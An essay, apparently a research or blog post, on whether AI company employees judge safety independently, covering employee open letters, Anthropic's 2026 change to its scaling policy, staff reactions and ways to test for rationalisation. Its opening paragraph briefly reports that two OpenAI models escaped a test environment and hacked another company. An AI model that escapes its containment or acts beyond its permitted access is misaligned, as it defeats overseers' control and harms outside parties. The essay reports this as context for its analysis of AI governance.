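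The signatories were also responding to events. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. That news could have led someone who would not have signed in June to sign in July, without any change in values.

Signing also did not require anyone to choose between safety and their employer's profits. The signatories pointed out that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. If all the leading developers slowed together, each would keep roughly the same position relative to the others. An employee could support a joint slowdown and still oppose any delay by her own company alone.

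According to The Hill, the signatories of a 2024 open letter, often called the "right to warn" letter, asked AI companies, including their own employers, to stop making agreements that forbid criticism over risk and to support a culture of open criticism. They complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves. They also wanted protection from retaliation, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

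| | "Right to warn", 2024 | "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026, first day |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 13 current and former employees | 1,134 employees |
| Anonymous | 6 (46%) | 267 (24%) |
| Who would have to act | The signatories' employers | The US government |

The number of signatories grew nearly ninetyfold in two years, but this doesn't mean that concern grew as much, because the first letter was riskier to sign and asked employers to give up some power over staff. The higher share of anonymous signatories in 2024 fits this explanation, though it could be chance. Thirteen people drawn at random from the July list would include six or more anonymous ones about 6% of the time. Each of the 13 signatures from 2024 is still better evidence of personal conviction than a typical signature from 2026.

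### When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Researchers can also test how independent employees' opinions are by checking whether staff changed their minds when company policy changed. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first adopted in 2023, set out the safeguards that the company would need before its models became more capable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the company's commitment to pause if those safeguards weren't ready. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of the policy that replaced this pledge with plans to publish safety goals and regular risk reports.

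Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded and ran Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic full-time in January 2025, led the change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published on the day of the announcement, he wrote that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. Zvi Mowshowitz collected other employees' reactions in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. There is some record of what three people had thought before.

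| | Earlier position | Position after the change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | The conditions for a pause were "very clear" (2023) | People should rely less on the case for such policies | Regulation was supposed to follow, and is now very unlikely |
| Drake Thomas | Presented the commitments as firmer than they proved (2023–24, by his own account) | The new policy is an improvement | Precise limits were hard to set years ahead, and other companies adopted little of the approach |
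| Holden Karnofsky | Wide agreement on pausing under certain conditions would be valuable (2023) | Pledges to pause alone were never a good idea | Binding commitments are harder to design well than he had thought |

Hubinger helped draft the original policy, and in 2023 he told a critic that anyone who thought it was vague had not read it. He now says he was describing where the limits were, not promising that Anthropic would never move them. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, says its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic like a sailor tied to a mast. If so, the commitment Hubinger now describes is much weaker than the one Anthropic's staff described to outsiders.

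Thomas admits that he felt something like grief for the spirit of the first version, and that he was among the employees who showed poor judgement in how they had described it. He also says he had been fairly open about thinking Anthropic was unlikely to pause alone.

Karnofsky denies that his basic view has changed. Readers commenting on his post quoted an earlier report where he wrote that developers would delay their work "if needed" until safeguards were ready. He replied that he had always hoped such policies would lead to regulation, and had always included escape clauses for cases where less careful rivals pressed ahead. Habryka, who accuses other employees of misleading him, agrees that Karnofsky was consistent in their conversations.

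Two more employees defended the change, though no earlier statements by them are available for comparison. Sam Bowman said that Anthropic had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be by now. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, said that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors raced ahead.

All five attributed the change to their beliefs about politics, rivals or the design of rules, and none said that safety had become less important to them. Their explanations are consistent with a change in beliefs but not values, but employees who had simply adopted the company's position would probably give similar ones.

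Thomas says that many staff could see early discussion of a similar policy as far back as January 2025, 13 months before the announcement. Comparing employees' statements from January and March 2026 would therefore cover the wrong period for detecting a change of mind. Influence also ran both ways, since Karnofsky arrived in January 2025 and was soon trying to change the policy himself. An employee and a company may agree because the employee persuaded the company.

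These five people are not a representative sample of Anthropic's staff, because all of them chose to comment in public and still worked there when they did. Colleagues who were dismayed may have kept quiet, told only their managers, or left.

### Whether insiders can judge their employer

In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen argues that safety researchers should not take jobs at AI developers. One of his reasons is that people who work long hours for a for-profit company, among colleagues with similar pay, become worse judges of safety. He also points out that managers can tell a researcher to do work she never agreed to do, and that she must comply or lose her job.

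His evidence for the effect on judgement is thin. He describes a safety researcher who offered to read his outline of the problem of controlling AI but never got back to him, apparently for lack of time. A lack of time could limit what the researcher reads without biasing her judgement.

Karnofsky provides better evidence for Ellen's view, although he opposes it. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed certain danger thresholds could have obliged Anthropic to pause, at great cost. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. Because of this pressure, he argued for removing the pledge to pause, so that staff could report risks honestly without forcing one. Ellen could reply that this makes honest reporting easier by removing its consequences.

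In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Karnofsky argued that some ways of reducing risk are open only to a company at the frontier. Such a company can develop cheap safety measures that rivals will copy, attract staff by being more responsible, and tell the world what the most advanced models can do. He later gave the example of Anthropic making its models refuse to help with chemical and biological weapons, even when users try to trick them, which took the cooperation of many departments. He believes the company would not have managed this without something like its scaling policy.

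He also rejects the idea that every developer would like to slow down but fears losing to the others. He thinks many of them don't believe in the risks or don't care. If everyone who shared his worries left the industry, he thinks progress would slow only slightly and the result would be worse on balance.

Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, its president and one of its co-founders. But he had that stake before he worked there, so it can't explain any difference between his views before and after he joined. Carlsmith believed before he joined that some developers would push ahead whatever anyone else did, so people can form that belief without working at Anthropic. They may even need to hold it before they will take such a job. The two men are also not independent examples, since both came from Open Philanthropy.

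A commenter who disagreed with Ellen argued that members of an organisation tend to converge in their beliefs, so a few people who warn persuasively about danger can make the whole company more careful. If that is right, the same process can also make those few people less worried. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how many of them there are and whether they work together. A safety researcher on a team of 30 has colleagues who share her fears, which she may lack if she works alone among product engineers.

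Ellen and Karnofsky could both be right. A researcher might invent a safety measure that every developer copies and also become too trusting of her employer. Her work would have reduced the risk, but outsiders should give less weight to her opinion that the company is careful.

### Learning or rationalising

When an employee comes to think better of her employer, she may have learned something or she may be rationalising, which means finding reasons for a conclusion that suits her. Asking her won't settle it, because a person who rationalises well believes her own reasons. A rule from probability theory can help if she applies it before she starts. What she believes now should equal the average of what she expects to believe later:

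belief now = (chance of good news × belief after good news) + (chance of bad news × belief after bad news)

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that her new employer would delay a dangerous model, and a 60% chance that what she sees at the company will raise this estimate to 70%. Her estimate must then fall to 20% in the remaining cases, since 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20 = 50. If she can't think of anything she might see there that would lower it, she should either raise her estimate today or distrust the higher one she expects later. Carlsmith partly addressed this by saying that he might come to see his move as a mistake and, if so, would admit it and leave, but he didn't list what would convince him.

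Forecasts that other people can check are better evidence still. Hubinger once predicted a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments would at some point force it to pause. Habryka opened a prediction market on the question, where people bet on the outcome, and according to Mowshowitz the odds have since fallen to about 0%. Hubinger's advice to rely less on such policies is the response one would hope for from someone whose forecast had gone badly.

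Agreement from outsiders, especially those with nothing to gain, also helps show whether employees could have reached a view without bias. Habryka thinks Anthropic should stop building more capable models and that it broke its promises. But he also thinks the old policy was unworkable and the company was right to abandon it. Anthropic's employees could therefore have reached that conclusion without bias, though his support does not extend to their other conclusions.

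Comparing rival companies would be a more general test. Employees of four developers of equal size could rank all four by how careful they are. If everyone agreed on the order, the average rank employees gave their own employer would be 2.5. An average of 1.5 would mean that many were wrong about their own employer. If the average was 2.0 when they joined and 1.5 two years later, the extra favouritism would have developed during the job. The change might not all be rationalisation, because people learn most about the company they work for. If all four companies were more careful than outsiders supposed, employees at each would have good reason to think better of their own employer.

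The clearest test would come if all developers could slow down together. Kaplan and Karnofsky argue that a pause by Anthropic alone would achieve little while others race. Kaplan signed the letter in July, asking for tools to slow every developer together, as someone who sincerely held that view might well do. Karnofsky has written that he wouldn't want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible. If governments build those tools and rivals agree to use them, the argument for carrying on will no longer apply. An employee who had learned that pausing alone doesn't work should then support the slowdown, even if it reduced the value of her equity, while one who had been rationalising would probably find another reason to continue.
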